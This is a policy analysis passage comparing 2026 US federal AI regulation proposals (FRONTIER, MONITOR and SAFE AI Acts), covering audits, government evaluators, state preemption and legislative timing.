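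The draft was stricter than the state laws in one way. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Illinois requires one audit a year. Whether exchanging state rules for more frequent audits would have improved safety depends on what the federal auditors examined, since audits that only check procedures can miss the same danger each time. Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats opposed the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

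House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By December the main proposals had changed considerably. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Each would set a common minimum, because it would not override stronger state laws, but Congress has not passed any of the three.

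| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

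The SAFE AI Act would add the most independent check, because government staff would test models themselves before a company used them internally or released them. They would not have to wait for the developer to point out a danger, whereas EASA in effect waited for Boeing to do so with MCAS. But evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to share its assumptions, so outside testers would still be useful.

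The White House has also moved towards more checking since its December 2025 order. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current approach to releases into law. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before the Illinois audit duty begins. A developer might hire the same firm for both audits. That would save money, but the firm would be likely to repeat any mistakes from the first audit in the second.

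Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats take control of Congress that month. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who co-led the first version of the FRONTIER Act but has not formally joined the new one.

Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in March 2027, most of its measures would not start until September 2028, although the government's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost immediately. State laws would still apply in the meantime because the bill sets only a minimum standard. A national standard that overrode stricter state laws could, with the same delay, leave developers without most of the state or federal rules for 18 months, unless Congress kept the state laws in force until the federal rules began.
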